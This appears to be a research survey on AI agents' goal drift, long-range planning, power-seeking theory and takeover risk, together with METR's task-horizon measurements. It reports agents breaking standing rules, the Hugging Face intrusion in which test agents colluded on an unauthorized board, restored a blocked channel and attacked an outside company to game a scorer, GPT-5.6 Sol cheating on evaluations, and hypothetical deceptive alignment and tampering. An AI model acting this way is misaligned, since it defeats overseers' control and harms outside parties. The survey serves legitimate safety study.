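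The results depended on the setting. In a simulated emergency room, where models were told to put insured patients first, most recovered from an inherited bad record. The task was only to sort a queue, which may have made the correct action easier to find. Each setting also had just two opposing goals, so the results are weak evidence about gradual changes to a complicated goal.

### When training favors something else

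In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when instructions conflict with values that a model appears to have learned in training. They gave coding agents running on GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 a standing rule that favored one value over another, followed by 12 requests in a row. Comments in the code argued against the rule. They ran each experiment ten times.

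In one experiment, the rule told agents to save time by skipping a repeated security check. Under pressure, GPT-5 mini broke this rule increasingly often, and by the ninth request it did so in every run. When the rule instead required the check and the pressure was to skip it, GPT-5 mini rarely did. GPT-5 mini and Haiku similarly favored privacy over useful data. Grok sometimes favored useful data instead, exporting personal records without removing the identifying details.

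The agents probably hadn't forgotten the rule when they planned to violate it, because it was part of the system prompt, the standing instructions that the software supplies to the model. They also kept working on the features the user had asked for. So a trained disposition can persist through a run and override part of the assigned goal. In these experiments it often led the agents to be cautious, but Saebo and colleagues warn that anyone who can edit the code could exploit it by inventing a security concern.

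### Restating the goal from outside

A reminder can come from very simple software. In another set of tasks that Salle and colleagues used, agents had to reproduce the results of research papers and tended to stop early. Whenever an agent sent a message without taking an action, the software sent a reminder to take the next step toward reproducing the paper, which kept the project going after the model would have stopped.

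A supervising model can also watch for drift. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes training one to do this and to correct the agent during the run. Drift can build up through actions that each look reasonable, so the supervisor has to compare the work with the original goal. If it judged only the latest step, it would approve every week's work by the manager whose target keeps moving.

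*The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (Arjmandi, 2026) provides weak evidence that storing commitments outside the model keeps an agent's goal the same. In an agent playing puzzle games, ordinary code stored the current plan and supplied it at each turn. Removing this store raised the measured rate of "goal abandonment" from 0 to 1. But the score counted departures from the plan that the full system would have made, which the agent no longer received, so the agent might have been pursuing the same goal in another way. The figure of 1 also rests on only two runs, and the system completed no levels in any of its 52 runs.

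### Long runs without deliberate pressure

*3D GameDev Arena* (Bai, Jian and colleagues, 2026) offers better evidence of how often agents lose their goals in ordinary work, which none of these pressure tests measures. Agents built 3D computer games from written specifications, starting from an empty folder. A typical build took several hours and about a thousand model calls, with several compactions. Another model then reviewed samples of each agent's work and judged whether they still served the task and whether they followed the agent's original plan.

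Over full runs, between 96% and 100% of the sampled work served the task. On the largest games, the share of GPT-6.1 Sol's work that followed its original plan fell to 91.4% in the last quarter of the run, but all its work in that quarter still served the task. Nearly all the unplanned work was useful, typically because someone had approved an addition after the agent wrote the plan. Kimi K3 scored lowest for staying on task, mostly because it broke rules about procedure, such as starting to code when it had been told only to plan.

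These agents changed their plans while keeping their goal, as a good replanner should. But the task was unusually easy to remember, since the unfinished game was always in the folder. Even the best system scored only 64.7 out of 100 for meeting the specification, so staying on task didn't guarantee success.

Even strong models can alter a goal while repeating it correctly. *CAVEAT* (2026) describes shopping tasks in which a user wanted a laptop that was light and had a long battery life, and ranked neither quality above the other. GPT-5.6 Sol often restated the request faithfully, then treated the quality mentioned first as more important. Asking an agent to repeat its goal would not reveal this change, which shows up only when the two qualities conflict.

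It can also be hard to tell whether a change is drift. According to *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026), testers have no agreed criterion for separating acceptable adaptation from drift. If the clinic's manager drops the top floor because the budget has shrunk, she may be serving the town's wishes or replacing them with her own. That depends on what the town would say about the change, which her weekly plans may not record.

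### Does the loop want anything?

Experiments on drift assume that an agent has a goal to lose. Soares goes further in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023), arguing that a system that completes long tasks in a surprising world has to keep steering back toward some target whenever an obstacle appears. Soares calls this "wanting" in the behaviorist sense, which describes what the system does and implies nothing about its feelings or inner workings.

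He adds that the target need not be the one an AI system's developers trained it to pursue. Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, but humans came to want food, warmth and admiration, and later invented birth control. An AI system might likewise learn a complicated mix of aims that matched its developers' goal only during training. It would then treat an attempt to shut it down as another obstacle to get around.

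Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied that a system can be good at answering "Which action would produce the most X?" without wanting X. His test is to ask the same system about Y. If its advice about Y is equally good, it has a general skill at linking actions to consequences, and the goal comes from the question. Similarly, if an engineer changes the target x* in a model predictive controller, the same program steers just as persistently toward the new target.

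Christiano also objected that the argument uses "want" in two senses. If wanting a result means steering around obstacles to reach it, then a system that carries out a long task wants the result by definition. But arguments about AI risk depend on a kind of wanting that people can't easily change or test, and a goal that changes with the prompt isn't like that.

He is right that the definition doesn't establish the danger. Another commenter gave the example of a chess program that finds a way to win against any reply but does nothing if someone swaps the pieces. An agent that builds clinics must cope with rocky ground and late steel deliveries, but it could do this very well and still stop when the town cancels the project. Whether an agent that is good at removing ordinary obstacles would also resist the people in charge depends on what else it has learned.

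Another reply in the thread proposes training an AI for long projects without training on their final results. For an objective six months away, a person would rate each hour of the AI's actions by how good they seem for that objective. The commenter thought such a system would be far more likely to want the rater's approval, or something else near-term, than the six-month outcome. He accepted that it might want something but doubted that this had to be a long-term goal, and he believed that the goal's time horizon matters a lot for how dangerous the system is.

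In this proposal, the raters keep track of the long-range goal. At 40 hours a week, they would make about 1,040 judgments in six months, each serving as the terminal value for one hour's work. The system could therefore have short-term goals even though the project lasted six months. The commenter conceded that such a system might perform worse than one trained on final results, but thought it unclear how much worse.

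The proposal has weaknesses even if it performs well. A system that wants approval has a reason to make its work look better than it is, and a rater may approve an action whose harm appears months later. If Soares's second claim is right, and the aims a system learns can differ from those its developers train for, hourly ratings don't guarantee that the system will care only about the current hour. It might come to care about the six-month outcome, because progress toward that outcome earned good ratings.

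Another reply accepts Christiano's claim about the component but applies the word "goal" to the whole loop. A commenter, trying to state the opposing case fairly, suggested considering the language model alone and then together with the software that repeatedly prompts it for the next step. The model alone might show no worrying goal even if the combined system steered persistently toward one. In this argument, developers would also have reasons to let the loop remove more obstacles by itself as tasks became harder. But the commenter expected strong forces against that outcome.

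The distinction matters because a model with no fixed goal of its own can still give dangerous advice. Suppose the software prompts the model each week for the action that would do most to get the clinic open, and the model predicts that the council is about to cancel the project. An accurate answer might be to hide the council's letter. The model would help with a car park instead if the question changed, but the loop prevents that change by following the model's advice. So Christiano's test can show that the model has no fixed goal without showing that the loop is safe.

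The loop can still be corrected if something stops it from acting on such answers. A later review of Soares's essay on the same forum notes that an AI may also want to act with integrity, which could prevail when it conflicts with the goal. Developers might also design the goal so that it doesn't encourage resistance, or keep people involved and avoid fully autonomous systems. The reviewer called all three difficult, but they show that persistence on a task doesn't by itself determine how an agent will treat its supervisors.

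### What would tell the views apart?

When Soares wrote in 2023, AI systems were poor at long tasks. Agents now work for hours on one project, so researchers can test the disagreement more directly. One test is to give the same model opposite goals in separate runs and look for an outcome it favors in both. If Christiano is right, the model should pursue each goal about equally well. A common aim that grew stronger as models handled longer tasks would support Soares. The coding agents' preference for security is a mild example of an aim that persists when instructions change, but it concerns how to do the work and doesn't show that the models favor any distant outcome.

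Results are harder to interpret when the goal changes during a run. Menon and colleagues rewrote the system prompt after 15 quarters, replacing the profit goal with the emissions goal. The GPT and Gemini models switched, while Qwen3 and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing profit. Those two may have been imitating the record of their earlier decisions rather than wanting profit. Repeating the test without that record would help show whether the old goal was in the text or in the model.

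In a more revealing experiment, researchers would warn an agent in a closed simulation that people are about to replace its goal, and give it a way to interfere. If agents that can do longer tasks interfere more often, given the same instructions and similar training in accepting correction, that would support Soares's view. If interference depends mainly on that training or on how the request is worded, that would support Christiano's. Comparing models trained on hourly ratings with models trained on final results would test the third proposal.

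Researchers could also replace the model halfway through the run and keep the files and software. If the loop kept resisting the change with several different models, but each model accepted it when started afresh, the goal would be in the loop. If one model kept resisting in new loops with different instructions, the goal would be in that model.

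## Does a takeover require long-range foresight?

Even if an AI system, or the loop around it, keeps one goal for years, it might fail to take power from people if that requires seeing years ahead. In *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argued in 2022 that AI will have the least advantage in long-range strategy. They thought this more likely true than false, but didn't claim to have proved it.

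### Diminishing returns to foresight

Weather forecasters with powerful computers predict tomorrow's weather much better than simple rules of thumb do, but a few months ahead they do little better than the seasonal average. Barak and Edelman expect the same of economies, politics and other systems in which many people interact. A forecaster's error grows as they predict further ahead until it matches that of a simple baseline, and beyond that point more intelligence hardly helps.

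In the earlier model of a project that strays from its course, foresight improves slowly as measurement becomes more accurate. If errors grow by 10% per step, measuring the starting state ten times as accurately extends predictions by only about 24 steps before they reach the same error. Measuring it a thousand times as accurately extends them by about 72 steps (calculated for this report).

If this is right, AI will help most with work that people can judge soon after it is finished, such as software or a bridge design. Barak and Edelman imagine two firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers, the other run entirely by AI. An AI adviser in the first firm might suggest selling a product at a loss to gain market share, and the managers could check whether market share rose. To do better, the AI chief executive would need strategies that show no measurable progress along the way,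 like a queen sacrifice in chess that can be justified only by working through a huge tree of replies, and the board would have to follow it blindly. Barak and Edelman find little evidence that such strategies work in the real world, which is much less predictable than chess.

As further support, Barak and Edelman cite the scores of Swedish men on army entrance tests. Chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees averaged about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, and doctors about 1.2. If processing information quickly were the key to leading a company, they would expect chief executives to come from the top 0.1%, about three standard deviations above the mean.

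But the scores are compatible with a large benefit from intelligence. Suppose success as a chief executive depends equally on twelve independent abilities, and the test measures one of them. People three standard deviations above average overall would then average only 0.87 standard deviations above average on the test (3/√12, calculated for this report), even though a higher score always helps. Paul Christiano made a similar objection in his own reply to Soares and called this the weakest point in the essay.

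### Two hypotheses about losing control

Barak and Edelman say that two hypotheses must be true for people to lose control. Hypothesis 1 is that a powerful AI with long-term goals will exist. Hypothesis 2 is that in several key fields, only AIs with long-term goals will be powerful. They grant for the sake of argument that someone may build a successful AI with long-term goals, and direct most of their criticism at Hypothesis 2. A hostile AI would face people who have their own AI tools. If AIs with short-term goals are about as powerful as those with long-term goals, these people should be able to defend themselves.

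In the essay, an agent has a goal if the simplest explanation of its past actions is that it was trying to achieve that goal. The goal is long-term if it requires planning on the scale needed to take over the world, over long periods and among many other agents. Such planning might include founding many companies to raise money, winning political campaigns in several countries and building laboratories in secret. By this definition, raising a company's value over the next decade is a long-term goal, while winning a chess game or choosing shares for next week is a short-term one.

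The definition combines how far off an AI's goals are with how far ahead it plans, so an AI with a distant goal and short plans, like the clinic's manager, would fit neither category well.

A commenter on the essay described an agent that writes the best long-term plan it can for a company's profits, carries out the first step, and then repeats the process. It only has to write one plan and take one step at a time, but it behaves as if it wanted long-term profit. One of the two essayists replied that this seemed closer to a long-term agent, because the quality of each plan depends on its predicted long-term results.

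The commenter also thought such an agent might disempower people without having planned to, once it found that it could. The essayist objected that if the agent could predict the value of doing this, its earlier plans would already include it. That is a good objection for an agent with an accurate long-range forecast. But an agent with a short planning window would include the opportunity in its plans only once it came within that window, so anyone who read the earlier plans might find no sign of it.

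### When neither side can see far

In the model with growing errors, an agent that keeps correcting its course can stay close to its target without predicting any of the disturbances. A limit on forecasting therefore doesn't by itself prevent a takeover.

People can replan too, so this doesn't refute Barak and Edelman. If neither side can see far, the outcome depends on which side takes better short steps and keeps pursuing its goal. A small advantage can be enough. Suppose one side has a 55% chance of winning each contest in a series of equal, independent contests. It will win most of 101 contests about 84% of the time, and most of 1,001 contests about 99.9% of the time (calculated for this report), without knowing in advance which ones it will win.

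Real conflicts aren't a series of equal contests. People start with control of the power supply and the data centers, and might respond to an early defeat by switching the AI off. An AI that plans only a short way ahead can also fall into a trap or take a step it can't reverse. The calculation shows that a lasting advantage in short steps can replace foresight, but it gives no reason to think that an AI would have such an advantage over people with AI tools.

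Whether people could match it depends on how well those tools serve them. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, pointed out that even short-term goals can be hard to specify. In a conflict fought by hacking, for example, people would have to define what their tools should prevent. Barak replied that hacking is fairly well specified, because people already catalog and score security flaws, and he expected both attackers and defenders to gain from AI. Kosoy agreed that hacking was an especially bad example for her argument, but added that a proof of security holds only if its assumptions do. An attacker who finds a flaw in the hardware can get around software that was proven secure, and defenses against biological attack are much harder to verify.

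Christiano raised a related problem. If AI systems become better than people at short tasks, people will depend on some of them to contain the others. If many of the systems are misaligned, meaning they have goals their developers didn't intend, the ones meant to contain the others might join them instead. People could then lose control even if Hypothesis 2 is false, because they couldn't rely on the short-term systems to work for them.

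### Growth that doesn't settle down

Kosoy also disputed the comparison with weather. Chaos erases the effects of a system's starting point if the system stays within fixed bounds, as temperatures do. But wealth and technology have no upper limit that matters on the scale of human plans, and both have grown for a long time without leveling off. An early lead in either can therefore grow instead of fading. If two firms start out equal and one grows by 2% a week and the other by 1%, the faster one will be about 13 times as large after five years (calculated for this report), even if its managers don't know what the world will be like by then.

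Barak answered that such a system has a predictable part and a chaotic part. A fairly simple rule can forecast the predictable part, and over long periods the chaotic part is just noise. More complicated rules tend to be more sensitive to noise, so a more intelligent forecaster gains little from them. Kosoy was unconvinced without a more rigorous statement of the argument. She added that faster processes steer slower ones, so a planner can start with the slow trends and work backward to what it should do now.

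Barak's answer is reasonable as a claim about forecasting, since it is easy to see that a growing firm will probably be in a better position later. But this predictability also helps an agent with a short planning window. If a simple rule identifies positions that are good in the long run, the agent can use that rule as its terminal value.

### Could short-term training produce long-term goals?

Barak and Edelman give separate reasons to doubt that AI systems will develop long-term goals. An agent rewarded only at the end of a long task seldom learns anything, because most attempts hit a dead end first. With a 5% chance of a dead end at each step, only about 0.6% of attempts survive 100 steps (calculated for this report). Barak and Edelman therefore expect developers to train powerful systems on short-term objectives. Such training would reliably produce a long-term goal only if pursuing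 that goal was linked to doing well on the short-term objective.

GPT-3, an early language model, learned to predict the next word of text written by people. It could have made its own future text easy to predict by writing "blah" over and over. The first few would have been poor predictions, but each one after that would have been nearly certain. GPT-3 doesn't do this because its training rewarded each prediction separately.

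Christiano agreed that AI will probably be comparatively better at short, well-defined tasks, but he described two other ways long-term goals could arise. In one, a company judges an AI programmer by results, such as user reports in the first hour after release, and the AI learns to tamper with the reports. The company later discovers this and trains the AI not to do it. The AI may stop tampering, or it may learn to tamper only in ways that nobody will ever discover. In the second case, it has begun to care about what people find out long after the task is over.

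The other possibility is deceptive alignment. An AI that already has a distant goal has a reason to do well in training, because doing well prevents training from changing that goal. Its scores then look like those of an AI that only wants to do the task. Christiano put the chance of a significant problem at 40% for tampering, which he called a wild guess, and at 25% for deceptive alignment.

In reply to the tampering example, Barak proposed dividing the work among AIs with separate objectives. One would write code, another would look for faults in it, and people would judge the results by measures they understand, such as how quickly a website loads. He also suggested that companies might not keep training an AI on the results of its own work after release. Christiano liked the division of labor but compared the human supervisors to a layperson settling an argument between two senior Amazon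 engineers who care only about looking good that day. He was fairly optimistic that such a system could work beyond human level but was unsure how far.

### Power as a terminal value

The commenter who described the profit-seeking agent also argued that an AI might be able to take over even if it was worse than people at long-range planning. If it can't tell which takeover plan would work, it doesn't have to choose one. It can gather resources and power, which are useful for most plans, and act when it has enough. This might not raise any alarm, since agents with harmless goals also gather resources.

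Such an agent would be using power as its terminal value. It could plan six weeks ahead and compare plans by how much money, computing power or influence each would leave it with. Suppose it could end up with either specialized equipment, worth 100 if its forecast is right and nothing otherwise, or cash, worth 60 either way. The equipment is the better choice only if the agent is more than 60% confident in its forecast. So the unpredictability that Barak and Edelman emphasize makes general-purpose power more attractive to an agent with a distant goal.

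In his exchange with Kosoy, Barak suggested calling a strategy purely long-term if no combination of short-term measures can explain it. Gathering money and influence isn't purely long-term by this test, because the agent makes measurable progress every few weeks. According to the essay, AI should therefore be good at this kind of work. The progress also gives people a chance to notice what is happening, if they can see the right accounts.

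One of the essayists responded by asking the commenter why an AI would be more likely to succeed this way than an ambitious person with short-term AI tools. The commenter thought such a person might well succeed, but called that a problem of misuse, which needs remedies such as coordination and government oversight. The essayist replied that the same kinds of remedies, along with the threat of retaliation, might also stop an AI with harmful goals, provided it was not much more capable than its human-run adversaries.

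Much of the argument depends on that condition, but the comparison is fair. People have long sought power for its own sake or for later use, and others usually resist them. An AI that gathers power would face the same resistance, and a rule such as "more money is better" wouldn't help it predict when a purchase would alarm a government. The AI also has to start using its power at some point. If another week of gathering always looks slightly better, it will keep putting off its goal.

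### A formal measure of power

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. In their model, a goal is a reward function R, which gives a reward for each state the agent might be in. They draw goals at random and average how well the best possible agent would do:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

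Here s is the current state, γ is the discount factor, V* is the highest total reward that an agent with goal R can expect from that state, and E is the average over the random goals. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent can't change the reward for its current state, and the factor in front turns the total into an average per step.

Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A shut-down agent stays in one state forever, so its power is 1/2, the average of one such number. An agent that can stay where it is or move permanently to a second state will pick the better of the two, so its power is 2/3. An agent that can choose freely among nine states has a power of 0.9 (calculated for this report).

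Turner and colleagues prove that a state offering all the options of another state, plus others, has at least as much power under most ways of shuffling the rewards among the states. They also prove that, for agents that maximize average reward over an unlimited future, avoiding shutdown is optimal under most reward functions. If rewards are random and an agent could settle in any of 99 other states, shutdown is the best choice only 1% of the time (calculated for this report). They conjecture that farsighted agents will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents.

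These theorems apply to agents that choose optimally in a finite world they can fully observe, so they don't cover an agent with a short planning window and a rough terminal value. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extends the results to many kinds of non-optimal agents. The main requirement is that changing the agent's goal can redirect it toward different outcomes.

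A short-sighted agent may also misjudge which positions are powerful. Other researchers calculated POWER for agents in simulated mazes. With a discount factor of 0.01, an agent had about equal power at every junction, because it counted little beyond its next move. With a factor of 0.99, power was concentrated in a few cells near the center of the maze. An agent with a short planning window would therefore need other information, such as a map or earlier experience, to know that the center is worth reaching.

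More options don't always give an agent more power over others. A car buyer who publicly binds himself never to pay more than $5,000 gives up options, but he may get the car for less as a result.

### From useful power to catastrophic power-seeking

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) argues that such theorems don't show that AI systems will try to disempower humanity. He separates three claims: that power would help agents achieve many different goals, that many agents will therefore pursue it, and that they will pursue so much of it that success would permanently disempower humanity. Arguments for catastrophe, such as Joe Carlsmith's, need the last claim, which is much stronger than the others. Thorstad says that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares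 about fairness and other people's welfare.

He makes three objections to the theorems. The first is that they mostly concern shutdown. They may explain why an AI that was already trying to disempower people would resist being switched off, but not why it would try to disempower them. An agent can seek power, in Turner and colleagues' sense, to save whales.

His second objection is a thought experiment called Dreamland. Suppose designers replace the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, in which the agent counts sheep and which it can never leave. If Dreamland has 900 states and the agent could settle in 99 others, then with random rewards Dreamland is the best choice about 90% of the time (calculated for this report). If this would work on real agents, designers have a simple way to make them safe. If it wouldn't, because an intelligent agent would see that Dreamland's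 states are all much the same, then we can't learn much about shutdown by counting states either.

The last objection is that shuffling an agent's rewards doesn't show what the agent is likely to want. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street and strongly disvalues robbing her. Swapping those values gives an equally valid reward function, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become a robber. Similarly, training doesn't assign values to outcomes at random.

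These objections make a convincing case against using the theorems to estimate the chance of a takeover. Turner and colleagues accept part of the point, noting that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. But Thorstad shows only that the leading arguments don't establish catastrophic power-seeking, not that it is unlikely.

He also cites language models' moral understanding. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up cancer research, it refused and gave sensible reasons. This is some evidence that such models won't interpret instructions as crudely as older examples suggest. It is weaker evidence about what an agent will do during a long task, because a model can restate a goal correctly and then act on a different one, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in the shopping tasks.

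Thorstad's distinction also applies to an agent that values power for its own sake. If the agent gives enough weight to avoiding harm to people, it will reject a plan that gains power by hurting them, however short its planning window. For many goals, extra power also stops being useful fairly soon. Once the clinic's manager has enough money for the building and a reserve for emergencies, another £100 million would barely help her open on time.

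### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated the incident for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They spent six days on site at OpenAI, according to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026).

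Harsh Shivam's *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate* is based on METR's findings and OpenAI's own report. OpenAI was testing whether the agents could find and exploit security flaws, and had reduced their safeguards to measure what they could do. The agents were supposed to work separately, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board. About 700 eventually took part in the activity against Hugging Face.

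The agents didn't originally aim to attack Hugging Face. According to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), many of them believed their assigned problems were impossible, and some of the problems were. The agents looked for ways to make the automated scoring system accept false solutions, and the attack became part of their research into that system.

The agents also adapted when OpenAI disrupted their communication. They had been leaving notes for one another on an internal software service since May. In early July, OpenAI took the service offline and rebuilt it, and on July 8 the agents found another way to use it for messages.

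The agents did some planning, at least in that they divided large problems into smaller tasks and assigned them to one another. Shivam reports that a single agent issued about 10% of all assignments during the periods when it was active. But the target emerged along the way and the agents replaced a lost channel, which fits step-by-step adaptation better than a long plan fixed at the start. We can't tell from the order of events how far ahead each agent looked, because an agent that planned weeks ahead and kept revising its plan could have left a similar record.

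The message board also helped the group persist with its aims, much as the contract and the Monday meeting help the clinic. One agent wrote "We should obey collective", hesitated, and then apparently let the other agents persuade it to run an experiment that would make it fail its own task.

On these accounts, the agents were trying to beat a test, which didn't require control over human affairs, so the intrusion wasn't an attempted takeover. People could also still respond. OpenAI invited outside investigators, slowed some of its research and strengthened its security and monitoring.

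Passing a test is a short-term goal by Barak and Edelman's definition, and they warned that short-term AI could carry many risks. The case supports that warning, because the agents shared tools and credentials and attacked an outside company when their only goal was their test results. The case doesn't show that they would have sought power on a larger scale, or could have kept it against determined opposition.

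Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, was more alarmed. She wrote that, compared with the incidents of six months earlier, this one felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". This is an expert's impression of how quickly the danger is growing, and there is no agreed scale for checking it.

The investigation depended on AI in the way that had worried Christiano. The investigators had too much material to read in the time available, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the intrusion. Mother Jones reports that they didn't notice any lies in its analysis but weren't confident they would have caught them.

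## Which horizon should an assessment of takeover risk measure?

The task horizon is the only horizon relevant to takeover risk that has a long series of published figures. The others are harder to measure, though some have more to do with whether a system would attempt a takeover.

| Measure | What it records | How to measure it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning window | How far ahead the agent works out consequences | Read its plans, or see how early it avoids a trap | Long-range information in a terminal value, and what the plans are for |
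| Goal reach | How far off the outcomes it cares about lie | Offer it trades between results now and results later | Whether it can bring those outcomes about |
| Goal persistence | How long one goal keeps guiding the work | Restart it, erase its notes or replace the model, and see whether the goal returns | Whether the goal is distant or harmful |
| Task horizon | The length of task it completes at a stated success rate | Run it on tasks that skilled people have timed | Why it succeeds, and what it wants |

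### How far an AI's concern must reach

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith lists conditions that an AI system would have to meet before it had a reason to try to take over. One is that the system must care about consequences far enough in the future for a takeover to succeed and for the system to use the power it gained. If it wants only to deliver a coffee within five minutes, and can't take over the world in that time, a takeover wouldn't help it do that.

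Suppose a takeover would take two years, and an AI system would need another six months to benefit from it. If the system cares only about the next twelve months, it has no reason to start. If faster AI cuts the takeover to four months, the same system could benefit with two months to spare, although its goal hasn't changed. So there is no fixed number of months or years above which goal reach becomes dangerous.

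A system's concern for future outcomes can also fade gradually. If it gives each week 1% less weight than the week before, an outcome thirty months away still gets about 27% of full weight. At 10% less per week, that outcome gets about one millionth of full weight (calculated for this report).

Carlsmith's time condition is about goal reach. He lists the abilities to make plans and to notice routes to a takeover as separate conditions. A system that plans one week at a time can meet the time condition if it judges each week's plan by its effect on an outcome ten years away. A system that simulates ten years of events to improve a score it receives tonight doesn't meet it.

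Carlsmith thinks the usual arguments for AI risk are weak here. Developers want systems that can, for example, make money over the next year, so there is reason to expect AI systems that care about outcomes a year ahead. That doesn't show that they would care about the whole future, which the arguments often assume. One exception to the condition is a system that valued power for its own sake, which would need only enough time to get it, though he considers this case less central.

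Even a system with a distant goal might not attempt a takeover. Carlsmith's other factors include the chance of success, how bad failure would be for the system, and how well it could do by harmless means. These matter far more if a takeover would probably fail than if it would be easy.

### Training time and planning time

Goal reach, or how far into the future a system's goals extend, is hard to observe, and training may be an unreliable guide to it. In reinforcement learning, developers reward a system for what its actions achieve within some limited period, T. In an online discussion with AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, another participant argued that a system trained this way should seek power only if the power is useful within T, which is currently short.

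Byrnes replied that no such T links how far ahead a system plans to the time over which training rewarded it. A person can picture a plan that takes decades, find its outcome attractive or unattractive, and act on that today. Byrnes's ten-year-old son has a thirty-year career plan, though all the rewards that shaped the boy arrived within ten years.

The reply is limited in scope because Byrnes was discussing "brain-like" AI, which nobody has yet invented, and set aside language models trained on problems with automatically checked answers. T may be more informative about those models, since training can't directly reward a consequence that arrives after the scoring. But developers sometimes use short training sessions to teach a concern for the distant future. Carlsmith gives the example of a company that trains a model to refuse to help with a bomb. The company wants the model to refuse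 even if the bomb wouldn't go off for ten years, but the training may score only a brief conversation.

T may also grow. Another participant in the discussion with Byrnes expected it to reach one year, or ten years, because many valuable tasks depend on long memory and don't split into short pieces.

A short T is therefore some evidence against distant goals, at least in today's language models, but an assessor shouldn't use it to measure goal reach, because a model with a short T could still have distant goals.

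### What the task horizon measures

METR pays skilled people to attempt software tasks and records how long they need. It then has an AI agent attempt the same tasks, usually six times each, and fits a curve to the results. The curve has the form

S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where S is the predicted success rate on a task that takes a person time t, and β sets how steeply success falls with length. At t = h the prediction is 50%, so h is the task horizon.

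METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon isn't how long an agent can act on its own, and that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A thousand one-hour math problems also don't make a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could each do one. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. An agent doing that kind of work has to replan, but it doesn't have to foresee the later problems at the start.

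When a model has a 50% horizon of two hours, its chance of success on a particular two-hour task can still be far from 50%. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had results that varied from run to run on the rest.

In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. When an agent fails only a handful of tasks, there is little data for estimating the task length at which its success rate drops to half.

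Cheating caused a different problem a month later, when METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol. The model tried to cheat more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software, and the result depended heavily on how the testers detected and treated these attempts. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. Cheating makes the result less reliable as a measure of capability, but it may be more informative than the result for assessing takeover risk, because it shows what the model does when breaking a rule would raise its score.

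METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November. It adds tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, along with more open-ended work, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were weaker where success required judgment. METR's staff asked them to design new tests for AI systems and found none of the designs useful.

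Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the task horizon greatly overstates what AI can do in real research. He writes that the horizon for OpenAI's internal work, at an 80% success rate, grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart had predicted. A horizon measured on software may also overstate how long a system could sustain a takeover attempt, because decisions such as whom to persuade or when to act openly can't be scored automatically.

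METR also does not present its capability tests as measurements of intent. METR (2026) used five demanding tasks to judge whether Claude Opus 5.5 would speed up AI research, and stated that it did not try to assess the model's alignment.

### Half-lives and recovery

If an agent can do an eight-hour job, why can't it do two in a row and complete a sixteen-hour one? Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, offers a simple answer. Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human working time. Then its success rate is

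S(t) = (1/2)^(t/h),

and h is a half-life, like that of a radioactive substance. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work has only a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's. The model also predicts that the task length for 80% success is about a third of the length for 50%. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR had measured 15 minutes and 59 minutes, or about a quarter, which Ord considered close enough given the noise.

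He suggested that long tasks consist of many parts, and that failing any one of them means failing the whole task. If so, the agents of the time weren't very good at recovering from their mistakes.

Suppose each step has a 1% chance of an error that ruins the run. About half of all runs survive 69 steps, since 0.99⁶⁹ ≈ 0.5. If the agent catches and repairs 90% of these errors before they do lasting damage, the chance of a fatal error falls to 0.1% per step, and about half of all runs survive 693 steps (both figures calculated for this report). Better recovery has lengthened the agent's horizon tenfold, even though the agent looks no further ahead. If each repair takes ten extra steps, the run becomes only about 9% longer.

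An agent that made a tenth as many errors in the first place would also reach 693 steps, and so would one that foresaw nine out of ten errors and avoided them. All three agents have the same task horizon, so a rising task horizon doesn't by itself show that planning windows are getting longer.

### Has recent growth come from recovery or foresight?

In February 2026, Ord changed his mind about the constant rate of failure. Gus Hamilton had fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data, in which a number k sets how the risk of failure changes as a task goes on. The risk stays constant if k is 1 and falls if k is below 1. Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* gives a typical k of about 0.6 for AI agents and about 0.37 for people. Newer models had improved by lowering the risk of failure at every point in the task, with hardly any change in k.

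These numbers matter for any project much longer than the horizon. With a constant risk of failure, an agent with a 16-hour horizon has about a 0.1% chance of finishing a 160-hour job, which is about a month of full-time work. The chance is 6% with k at 0.6, and 20% with the human value of 0.37 (calculated for this report). Data on short tasks can't settle which value of k is right.

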